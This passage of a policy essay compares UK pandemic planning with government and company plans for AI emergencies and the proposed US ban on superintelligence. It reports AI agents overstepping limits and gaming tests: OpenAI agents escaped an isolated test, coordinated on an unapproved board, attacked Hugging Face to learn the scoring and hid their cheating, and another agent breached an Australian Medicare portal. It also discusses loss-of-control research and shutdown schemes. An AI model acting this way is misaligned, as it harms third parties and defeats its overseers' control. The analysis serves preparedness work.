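The Inquiry found that recent outbreaks of SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. It therefore rejected some officials' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen. It accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, as experts across the Western world had advised. Officials were therefore right to put flu first, but they were wrong to plan for nothing between a flu pandemic and a small outbreak.

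### Coping instead of preventing

The 2011 strategy asked local planners to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in fifteen weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. It said that Britain would almost certainly be unable to keep a new flu virus out, and that efforts to slow its spread would probably have little success. Hancock told the Inquiry that this was "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic", not for preventing one. He had been health secretary for about eighteen months when Covid-19 arrived and had not replaced the strategy.

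Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed with the criticism. He thought the government had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it also needed a practical plan in case everything else failed. He was surely right, because hospitals and mortuaries need to know how bad things could get. An estimate of what happens if nobody intervenes is a good starting point for deciding how to intervene. Planners went wrong by treating it as the expected result, much as the public had in 2009. They had estimated the loss, L, in the break-even formula, but had hardly considered what share of it, r, they could prevent.

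In October 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, warned the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment unevenly to prevent emergencies, though fairly well to handle them. He raised the problem twice more in 2014 and later said he had begun to sound "like a broken record".

Because officials had not planned to suppress a pandemic, they had not assessed the harm that suppressing one might do. In 2022 a government board noted that lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020, and that risk assessments had not covered such measures. The Inquiry estimates that Covid-19 cost the government more than £376 billion in total. George Osborne, chancellor of the exchequer until 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for a policy of telling everyone to stay at home for months. The government abandoned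 the 2011 strategy when the pandemic struck and had to improvise.

The scenario may also have slowed the government down in early 2020. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, Mark Sedwill, then the country's most senior civil servant, told the Inquiry that the government had focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was. If Sedwill is right, officials spent too long debating whether to believe the scenario, which is a different problem from 2009, when many people took the worst case too literally.

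### What has changed

The Inquiry recommended moving from single scenarios to a wider range, and giving more attention to prevention, to risks that set off other risks, and to vulnerable people. In January 2025 the UK government replied that it "broadly agrees" with the recommendations and set out actions on all of them.

Officials had already recast the pandemic risk in 2022 as a more generic scenario instead of a single disease. The Cabinet Office listed variations in the 2023 Register, including a coronavirus, an enterovirus (usually mild, but can cause serious illness if it infects the nervous system) and a sexually transmitted infection. In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency published its first national assessment of health risks, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition*, which has a separate reasonable worst case for each hazard.

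In 2025 the UK government held a national pandemic exercise called Pegasus, which involved every region and thousands of people. The government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), part of a pandemic strategy published in March 2026, explains that the organizers deliberately chose a scenario unlike earlier pandemics. The strategy draws on early findings from the exercise, mainly that the four UK nations must work closely together and that ministers need access to a broader group of scientific advisers. These findings are sensible, but they are little evidence of whether Britain could now contain an unfamiliar disease.

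Britain's main worst-case scenario has a new name but similar figures. The 2026 strategy gives 840,000 deaths and 1.34 million people in hospital from an unmitigated respiratory pandemic in which half the population falls ill. In a population of 67 million, that means 2.5% of the sick die and 4% go to hospital. The 2011 flu strategy also assumed that 2.5% would die, and 4% was the top of its range for hospital care. The 2026 Register calls the threat "disease X", meaning an unknown disease, and its guide says that more or fewer people could fall ill. But planners who look only at the headline figures will still be planning for something very like the flu pandemic assumed in 2011.

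### Several scenarios or flexible capabilities?

The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the risk assessment for the government in 2021, recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. The Inquiry agreed and suggested that a pandemic strategy should consider diseases that kill from 0.01% to 10% of those infected, and beyond. Several scenarios are harder to mistake for a forecast than a single one, and planners can see which preparations would be useful in most of them. A laboratory that can quickly develop and run new tests would help against almost any disease, while face masks would do nothing against one that mosquitoes carry.

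Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit until 2020, objected that the unit did not have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity is a good reason not to write several scenarios for every risk, since four for each of the 87 in the current Register would mean 348 assessments. But given the damage Covid-19 did, it does not justify ruling out a few more for pandemics. Officials could add a scenario whenever it would require different preparations, even if the death toll would be similar. By that test, a coronavirus pandemic would have warranted its own scenario alongside influenza.

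The Academy also argued that likelihood should not be the main way of ranking risks, because officials often cannot estimate it with confidence. The Inquiry agreed, as did Oliver Letwin, a former minister for resilience, who thought that very unlikely events with huge effects need planning too. Clarke's view is similar, and the scenario based on SARS supports it, since officials planned for the outbreak that experts could call likely and neglected a larger one whose likelihood experts could not estimate. But considering likelihood also keeps the list of risks from growing without end. The Academy would rank risks by impact and by how well prepared the country is, which would help officials find where preparation is weak but not decide which remote dangers to leave out.

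Others would rely less on scenarios and more on capabilities, meaning the people, equipment and facilities that a government can use in many emergencies. Whitty spoke of "building blocks", and Christopher Wormald, the health department's top official, told the Inquiry that the department had been "overreliant on plans, period." The 2026 strategy adopts this approach and lists five routes of infection that governments should prepare for: through the air, by mouth, by touch, through blood or sex, and through carriers such as mosquitoes.

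The 2011 strategy also called for plans that would suit "a wide range of scenarios", which officials summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but nobody had built the means to test and trace people on a large scale. A list of capabilities also doesn't show how many tests or nurses the country would need, the same problem that Louisiana's planners had with buses. Capabilities are probably the better investment, and planning against several different scenarios is the best way to decide how much to buy and to check that it works.

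Capability planning will also produce false alarms. The 2026 strategy accepts that acting early can mean large responses to outbreaks that never become pandemics. Ministers will then have to defend the expense, as they did after swine flu, to a public that saw very little happen.

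## Government plans for an AI emergency

Britain's planners treat AI as a danger that builds slowly. But in the summer of 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, caused two sudden incidents. In June an agent from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, breached a portal for Australian Medicare data. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither was a catastrophe, but they were the first real test of government and company preparations for an AI emergency.

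Much of what governments have in place is reporting law, which specifies whom a company must notify and how quickly. This differs from a response plan, which specifies who then takes charge, who may switch systems off, and which people and equipment stand ready.

### What governments have in place

China has gone furthest in writing AI into its general emergency planning. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new national emergency plan. Its official text mentions AI security only once, in a long list of things for officials to monitor that also includes earthquakes, animal diseases and unusual movements in finance. The plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social order, and does not name AI under any of them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama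 and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the plan's scope in taking it as evidence that China classifies AI incidents alongside natural disasters. An AI incident would probably count as a cybersecurity or data accident, which the Cyberspace Administration coordinates.

Other parts of the plan are more useful for AI than that single mention. Officials grade most emergencies on a four-level scale. Provinces normally run the response to the top two levels, cities and counties run the rest, and national leaders can take over. The plan calls for "extreme-case thinking", and officials must raise the response level decisively for events that are improbable, very dangerous and out of the ordinary. They must also immediately report anything that could become an emergency at the top two levels, even if it doesn't yet meet the criteria.

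TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, set out the country's levels for AI incidents in a separate guide in September 2025. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the guide has ten categories of incident, including data leaks and cyberattacks. It ranks severity by the importance of the services and data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. Digital Policy Alert lists the four levels in the 2024 draft as particularly severe, severe, moderate and general. Companies are supposed to write measures for each category and level, set up and train a response team, and hold exercises.

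This response plan is mainly for chatbot services that leak data or produce forbidden content. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that China's current AI rules mostly target harms of that kind. But the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and that people may not be able to predict or control how fast it develops. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called that same September for China to quickly set up a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks.

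The United States has no comparable document for AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told officials to add AI to the standards and equipment of incident response teams, revise the government's cyber incident playbooks and set up a center for sharing information about AI threats. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, examined these items that November in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), which calls the plan an ambitious foundation but "a high-level blueprint" that leaves open questions about authority.

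In a real emergency, American officials would most likely fall back on the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. Under it, the FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victims, and the intelligence agencies support both. The government scores incidents from 0 to 5. A level 3 incident is likely to harm interests such as public health, national security or the economy, and is enough to bring the agencies together in a coordination group. A level 5 incident imminently threatens infrastructure on a wide scale, the stability of the government or American lives.

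The Civil Contingencies Act gives British ministers broad powers to make emergency regulations for up to 30 days at a time. They could perhaps use these powers to order a data center in Britain to shut down, but not one abroad. Australia's general crisis framework puts a minister in charge of each kind of crisis, including cyber incidents. Australian law also requires owners of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyberattacks within 12 hours of noticing them, though others may learn of an attack before the owner does.

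### Duties to report

Several newer laws put the duty on the AI developer instead. The table lists the main deadlines and China's general rule for cyber incidents, which Inside Privacy describes.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | In force since January 2026 |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Other "critical safety incidents" | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
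| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Voluntary, but one way to comply with the AI Act |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Voluntary, but one way to comply with the AI Act |
| China, cyber incident rules | "Relatively major" incidents, such as a leak of a million people's data | 4 hours, with a full report in 72 | In force |

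How an incident is defined matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Under California's law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So if a company lost control of an agent and it broke into a foreign government's computers, the company might not have to tell California. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits such a case much better.

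California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. That is a sensible place for them, but the law doesn't require the office to have a plan for responding to them.

The United States and China have also begun to make arrangements with each other. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that, after a summit, the Americans had announced regular talks and a channel for AI incidents. A channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other, which is the danger in Clarke's scenario of an explosion over Karachi. A telephone line is a very cheap precaution against a war, but it only lets the governments share information, and both would still have to decide how to respond.

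### Choosing scenarios without agreed odds

Nobody has agreed odds for an AI catastrophe, so each of the main proposals needs another way to justify its choice of scenarios.

In July 2025, the American research institute RAND published one of the first detailed proposals, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It concentrates on cases where people can no longer adequately restrain a general-purpose AI system. The paper relies on warning signs that researchers had already seen in advanced models, which showed some capacity for deception, self-preservation and copying themselves. More capable models might use such abilities to escape oversight. This is still an argument from possibility, but it has more evidence behind it than the strangelet scenario because people have partly observed the behavior it describes.

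Zhang and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in November 2025 under another title, choose two scenarios. In one, an AI system gives malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction. In the other, an AI system evades its creators, acquires resources and copies itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that TC260 already recognizes both dangers, so they don't have to persuade Chinese officials that either is possible.

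They mainly propose that China require "frontier safety policies", in which a developer says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The writer Holden Karnofsky calls these "if-then commitments" and argues that people can agree on them without agreeing on whether the danger is close. The commitments work as a stopping rule, because a developer needs an expensive safeguard only when a test shows that a model has the relevant ability.

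The rule depends on accurate tests and on companies keeping their promises. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently when they are being tested. Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and Zhang and colleagues report that eight had not done so. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, because it could not solve a collective problem alone. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that governments should make the policies binding.

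CNAS covers a wider range of risks, including autonomous cyberweapons, help with biological weapons and destructive malfunctions. It argues that safeguards take time to build, so a government that waits for full evidence will have nothing ready. It adds that a disaster could set back American AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. This gives even people who care mainly about the industry a reason to prepare, although it may also tempt them to prepare mainly for the backlash.

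In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) starts from whether people could recover control. He adopts the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. He plans a response only for the extremely costly cases. For the impossible ones, he proposes changes made beforehand that would make regaining control possible, though still costly. Clarke similarly conceded that a true worst case in Prince William Sound would leave nothing to plan.

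The break-even formula makes the missing odds less of a problem for the cheaper preparations. Suppose contacts, plans and exercises cost $20 million a year and would reduce the loss from a $100 billion AI incident by 1%. They are worth having if such an incident has at least a 2% chance of happening each year. But if the worst plausible loss is $1 billion, the same program saves at most $10 million a year, which is less than it costs, even if the incident is certain.

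### Who would switch things off

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They ask developers to write and rehearse procedures for passing a warning upward, and governments to agree on a shared definition and consider mandatory reporting. They don't settle who would order a shutdown.

CNAS is more specific about institutions and would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small technical body in the Commerce Department, the lead agency for AI risks. A working group under the National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the rest of the government and prepare contingency plans. CNAS also asks for regular exercises with companies and a formal review after each incident. Zhang and colleagues rely on companies and data center owners to act first. Companies can suspend a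 dangerous model, and data center owners can cut off the computing power that an escaped model would need.

Gruetzemacher offers the most detailed scheme. He separates accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from adversarial cases, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and reset easily, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. For adversarial cases, he recommends escalation, in which people authorize each step and keep it in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

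| Class | Against an adversary | For an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little or no disruption to infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, other AI systems sent against it | Automatic kill switches, steps that need human approval |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting networks and computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
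| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Automatic action suits the lower classes of incident because false alarms cost less there. Suppose a breaker trips by mistake once every 1,000 days, and a real incident happens once every 10,000 days. The breaker will trip about eleven times for each real incident. If each trip costs $10 million, stopping one incident costs $110 million, which could easily be worthwhile. If each trip disconnects a country's networks and costs $10 billion, stopping one incident costs $110 billion.

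Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of measures becomes justified when the damage from the incident roughly matches the damage the measures would do. This rule could make officials act too late. A shutdown can't undo damage already done, so its value depends on how much further damage it would prevent. If a shutdown would do $100 billion in damage, and losses from the incident start at $1 billion and double every hour, officials following the rule would wait nearly seven hours and miss the best time to act. Elsewhere he compares the harm from the most drastic measures with the threat itself, which is the better test.

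Class 2 is the most troubling part of Gruetzemacher's scheme. He thinks that shutting down power could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he reserves it for the imminent disempowerment of humanity and asks for extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level. A simple expected-loss calculation would justify a shutdown at a much lower probability. If a shutdown would kill 80 million people and had a 50% chance of saving eight billion, it would break even at a 2% chance that the threat was real. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 shutdowns would each kill 80 million people when there was no real threat, based on an estimate that frightened officials might have made in an afternoon. His demand for near-certainty is therefore easy to understand. But he concedes that certainty may not come in time, and suggests that operators might need standing instructions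 to turn off the power if they can't reach anyone, which would be a serious danger in itself.

His recommendations for what to build beforehand are easier to accept. Robots' hardware could require regular permission from computers under human control. Power stations could have physical off switches that no hacker can bypass and that take two people to reset. Stocks of food and medicine would make a shutdown less deadly and help in many other disasters. He also warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies that would restart the emergency if the restrictions were lifted too early.

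Gruetzemacher leaves out how anyone would detect such an incident, confirm it, or tell an accident from an adversary's action, and he says little about how countries would cooperate. These omissions are large because his scheme depends on knowing which kind of incident has begun. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival scheme based on degrees of lost control, which Gruetzemacher considers the most thorough and specific plan before his.

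### What happened in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in began with a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had meant its agents to stay isolated, but they reached the internet and attacked the platform. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

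Detection came too late to prevent the break-in. An attack with hundreds of participants is conspicuous, so OpenAI's monitoring must have been poor at noticing agents acting together, or at getting someone to respond. Disclosure was faster, and CNAS dates OpenAI's public statement to 21 July. CNAS calls the incident the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test and hacking into another organization.

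By Gruetzemacher's definition, this was not a loss of control, because OpenAI could regain control without great cost. It closely resembles his example of a Class 0 incident, in which the developer stops the agent and moves later tests somewhere more secure.

Notification went worse in Australia. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the agent breached the portal in June, and the government learned of it only in September. For at least two months, officials could not check the portal for damage, warn anyone or look for the same weakness elsewhere. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A five-day deadline like the EU's would have helped only if OpenAI knew what had happened, since these deadlines start when the company finds out.

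The Medicare breach also shows the weakness of ranking incidents by harm. Its effects were minor, so it would score low on the American scale and probably on China's, even though an agent had entered a government system without authority and the next one might do more damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* ranks incidents partly by how far people have lost control, up to Level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work. A harmless escape would rank higher on a scale like that. This is Woo's argument about near misses, and it supports China's rule that officials must report anything that might become serious.

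As far as is publicly known, the authority to stop the agents in July lay with the company. California's law relies on disclosure and fines, and gives nobody the power to shut an AI system down. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict or recall a model that is on the market, but that power seems poorly suited to agents in an internal test. China acted more directly in early 2026 over OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Zhang and colleagues describe how regulators quickly restricted its use in state companies and government agencies, while the national cyber emergency team warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important data. A government can impose such restrictions more easily on its own offices than on a private laboratory.

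### What OpenAI changed

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training its models. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Yet CTech reports that within days of disclosing the attack, the company redistributed the work of its Preparedness team, whose job was to anticipate extreme scenarios and develop ways to prevent or contain them. OpenAI did not end the work, and redistributing it may involve more people, but it can also leave nobody clearly responsible. Alyeska made a similar choice before 1989, when it gave its spill response to people with other duties.

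OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second case, in which a research model gained limited internet access despite the early fixes. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

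Thirty-five seconds is impressive, but it is measured from the order to halt. Most of the delay in 2026 came before the order, while agents did things that nobody had noticed or that nobody with authority had heard about. A company that takes a day to notice a problem gains little by cutting the halt from 35 seconds to ten.

### The companies' "day after" exercises

Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also been privately working through scenarios for the aftermath of a disaster. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

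According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives assume that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down, but expect this to be difficult because Congress may lack the expertise, the economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download capable models. The companies know that regulation can't pass now, and want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after an emergency. OpenAI told Curi that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

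Preparing for a political crisis is reasonable, and officials who understand the technology would probably respond better. The companies may also hold technical drills that executives don't discuss with reporters. But a plan to protect an industry's reputation after a blackout would not help restore power. If executives really expect a disaster within a year, they have strong reasons to rehearse it with the utilities and banks that would suffer.

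RAND's exercises are closer to what a government needs. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran a "robot insurgency" exercise four times. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants. In their scenario, the accidental release of an AI-designed virus starts a pandemic.

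### Checking two of the plans

The questions that exposed Alyeska's oil spill plan can also be put to China's national plan and OpenAI's halt procedure.

| Question | China's national plan, used for an AI incident | OpenAI's halt procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone done what it promises? | Yes for floods and epidemics, but there has been no AI catastrophe to try it on | OpenAI has paused training for days, which is easier than halting in seconds |
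| Would it work on a bad day? | Officials can escalate early, but have no authority over computers abroad | Only if someone notices in time and the model is still on OpenAI's computers |
| Does it need everyone to agree at once? | No, there is one chain of command within China | No, but the company that gives the order also bears the cost |
| Has anyone tested it near full size? | It requires regular drills but specifies none for AI | Models constantly test the containment, which is not the same as halting everything at once |

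China's plan promises almost nothing specific about AI, so it is not a fantasy document in that respect. Its weakness is closer to that of the Hurricane Pam plan, which left transport unsolved. The general emergency system exists, but somebody still has to work out which engineers would answer a call at night and what they would be allowed to disconnect.

OpenAI has made a definite promise, as Alyeska did when it predicted how much oil it would recover, but OpenAI's is easy to check. An outside evaluator could order a halt without warning, on a busy day, and time how long it takes for every job to stop. The 35 seconds is only a design figure until someone runs such a test. The procedure also can't do much about a copy of a model that has already left OpenAI's systems, and a halt is of little use against models that anyone can download. Curi reports similar doubts among experts about a proposal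 in Congress, popular with some members of both parties, to require a kill switch on advanced AI.

### Too varied to script, or already covered?

One objection to this planning is that AI emergencies may be too varied to plan for in detail. RAND's two exercises support this objection, because a robot insurgency calls for people who can cut networks and power, while an engineered virus calls for vaccines and hospital beds. A detailed plan for one would be nearly useless for the other, and the real emergency might resemble neither.

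This is a good argument against writing a long, detailed plan, but a weaker one against preparing at all. Supporters of all-hazards planning would answer that, whatever an AI system has done, somebody has to notice it, contact the developer, identify the model responsible, stop it if possible and warn its other users. Governments can prepare for those tasks without predicting the event. They would still need a few specific scenarios to work out how much capacity to buy, as Louisiana did with its buses.

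Others may argue that existing cyber plans are enough. Both incidents of 2026 were breaches of computer systems. The American plan ranks attacks by their effects, so it applies whether the attacker is a spy, a criminal or a piece of software, and the agencies that carry it out know their roles. A separate AI plan could leave two sets of officials arguing over who is in charge, as officials did for days in Prince William Sound.

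Somani and colleagues reply that firewalls, malware detection and similar defenses are essential but may not be enough, especially if an AI system gains control of large resources before anyone detects it. Cyber plans also have more ordinary gaps. They treat the attacker as someone to identify and pursue, but a company may be able to stop its own AI agent in under a minute if the victim knows whom to call. Cyber plans also won't help much with a biological virus once it has infected people.

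Extending the cyber plans is probably better than replacing them. The plans need emergency contacts at each AI developer, a duty to report escapes that did no harm, and an advance decision about who may order that a model be stopped. CNAS similarly recommends that officials include AI companies when they revise the government's cyber playbooks. These changes would cost little and would have helped in both 2026 incidents.

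Gruetzemacher's more drastic measures would require a way to communicate without the usual networks, which ordinary cyber plans may lack. If officials have to cut the networks to contain an AI system, they also cut the lines they would use to coordinate the response. The planners of Hurricane Pam never got to communications, and planners for an AI emergency would do well to start there.

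## Proposals to halt superintelligent AI

Emergency plans assume that people will still be able to respond. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar doubt that anyone could respond to an AI system much smarter than its makers. In September 2026, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to stop companies from building one. A ban would cost vastly more than a response plan, which makes it harder to justify by the worst case alone.

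### What the Act would do

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The second is any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the American government. The bill would ban developing or deploying either kind.

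The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the United States would also seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere.

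In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let the companies continue because their own leaders admit that they don't fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), his announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions.

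Some employees of AI companies support the bill, for different reasons. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, made a possibilistic argument in his statement of support, writing that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, made a probabilistic argument when he called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. If Scholz is right, an ordinary expected-loss calculation is enough to justify drastic action.

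Opponents object that the bill is too broad. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that it would criminalize today's AI. The sponsors' summary partly supports this objection, because current models already match skilled people at many kinds of mental work. The harm from the pause is also hard to predict, because the pause would last until the new department wrote its rules. Depending on their view of AI, a president could prolong the pause for years or end it quickly with weak rules.

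Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

### Two very different dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause, thinks there is very little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

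Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, the AI evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this they infer that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate. In their most aggressive forecast less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. The new forecast depends on a rough estimate, since METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

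The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey in April and May 2026. Respondents forecast when most of a panel would agree that AI could outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

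The two groups were forecasting slightly different things. The panel's version had to be on sale, affordable and widely recognized, which could happen years after a laboratory built it. But beating top experts is a harder standard than beating good professionals, so the different definitions can't explain most of the gap.

Recent experience favors the earlier dates. The panel's median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Even so, forecasters who changed their dates so much in three months may have to change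 them again.

The probability of an AI catastrophe is the chance that highly capable AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, so neither date is enough to estimate it. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does arrive, while another gives 20% and 30%. The person who expects AI sooner puts the overall risk at 0.9%, and the other at 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows that people do separate the two questions. About 58% of its experts and 70% of its superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive.

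Lifland and colleagues make a separate claim about danger, that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The date such AI arrives mainly determines how long governments have to prepare. A department that took three years to set up would be too late for an arrival in 2027 and very early for one in 2050.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

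The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They point out that insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from earlier crashes, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can use physics and the frequency of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of an enormous one. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

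That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

A good track record doesn't show whose judgment to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing reliably which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. Someone who routinely assigns a 1% probability to one-in-a-million dangers could therefore have an excellent record.

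The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It favors "resilience", which means acting beforehand to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. It recommends "no regret" measures that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. It also argues that limits on who may build powerful AI would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Such limits might also increase the danger, because if everyone depends on a few companies' models, one flaw affects everyone and fewer outsiders can study how to make the models safe.

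A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, let alone that it would probably make extinction more likely, as they claim. They answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. But developers may be imposing a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, and that also needs justifying.

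Kapoor argues for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Downes, an education researcher who disagrees with the essay, lists its three objections to extraordinary measures: they restrict people because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, they restrict people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and they bypass normal government. The last objection hardly applies to an act of Congress. Requiring demonstrated harm is reasonable for most dangers, but nobody could demonstrate extinction until it was too late.

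Gruetzemacher also finds resilience more practical than slowing AI down, but it has to be in place before an irreversible loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some resilience measures, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Kapoor's essay also discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience. A country that rejects a ban in favor of resilience could therefore end up with neither.

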